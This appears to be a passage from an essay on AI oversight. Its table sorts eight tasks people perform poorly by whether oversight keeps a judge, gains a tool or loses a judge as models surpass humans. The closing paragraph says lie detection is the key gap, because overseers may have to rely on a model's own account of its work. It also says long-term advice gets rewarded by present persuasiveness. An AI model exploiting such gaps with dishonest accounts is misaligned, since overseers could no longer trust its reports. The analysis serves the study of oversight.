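The table gives a rough sorting of the eight weak tasks by what happens to oversight when models match or pass most people.

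| Weak task | Effect on oversight | What can do the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated professional judgment | Keeps a judge | Panels of people, with a consistent model as one more opinion |
| Probability and confidence | Keeps a judge for short-term questions | Outcomes |
| Lie detection | Loses a judge | Nothing reliable outside staged tests |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | Keeps a judge | Trained examiners, tested on pairs with known answers |
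| Mental arithmetic and working memory | Gains a tool | Calculators and proof checkers |
| Sustained attention and proofreading | Gains a tool | AI critics tested on planted errors, with people confirming what they find |
| Attributing anonymous text | Keeps a judge for now | People who often use AI |
| Predicting study results | Keeps a judge | The results, once someone runs the study |

A task is a problem for oversight when people judge it badly and there is no other way to settle the answer. People are very bad at long multiplication in their heads, but that doesn't weaken oversight, because the answer can be checked another way. How badly people do at a task therefore doesn't determine where it falls in this table.

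Lie detection is the clearest case, and it affects many of the others. A person who can't check a model's work directly may have to rely on the model's account of it and judge whether that account is honest. Long-term forecasts pose a similar problem. A developer who trains a model to give advice about the next 20 years can't wait for the outcomes, so the reward has to come from what people find convincing today.
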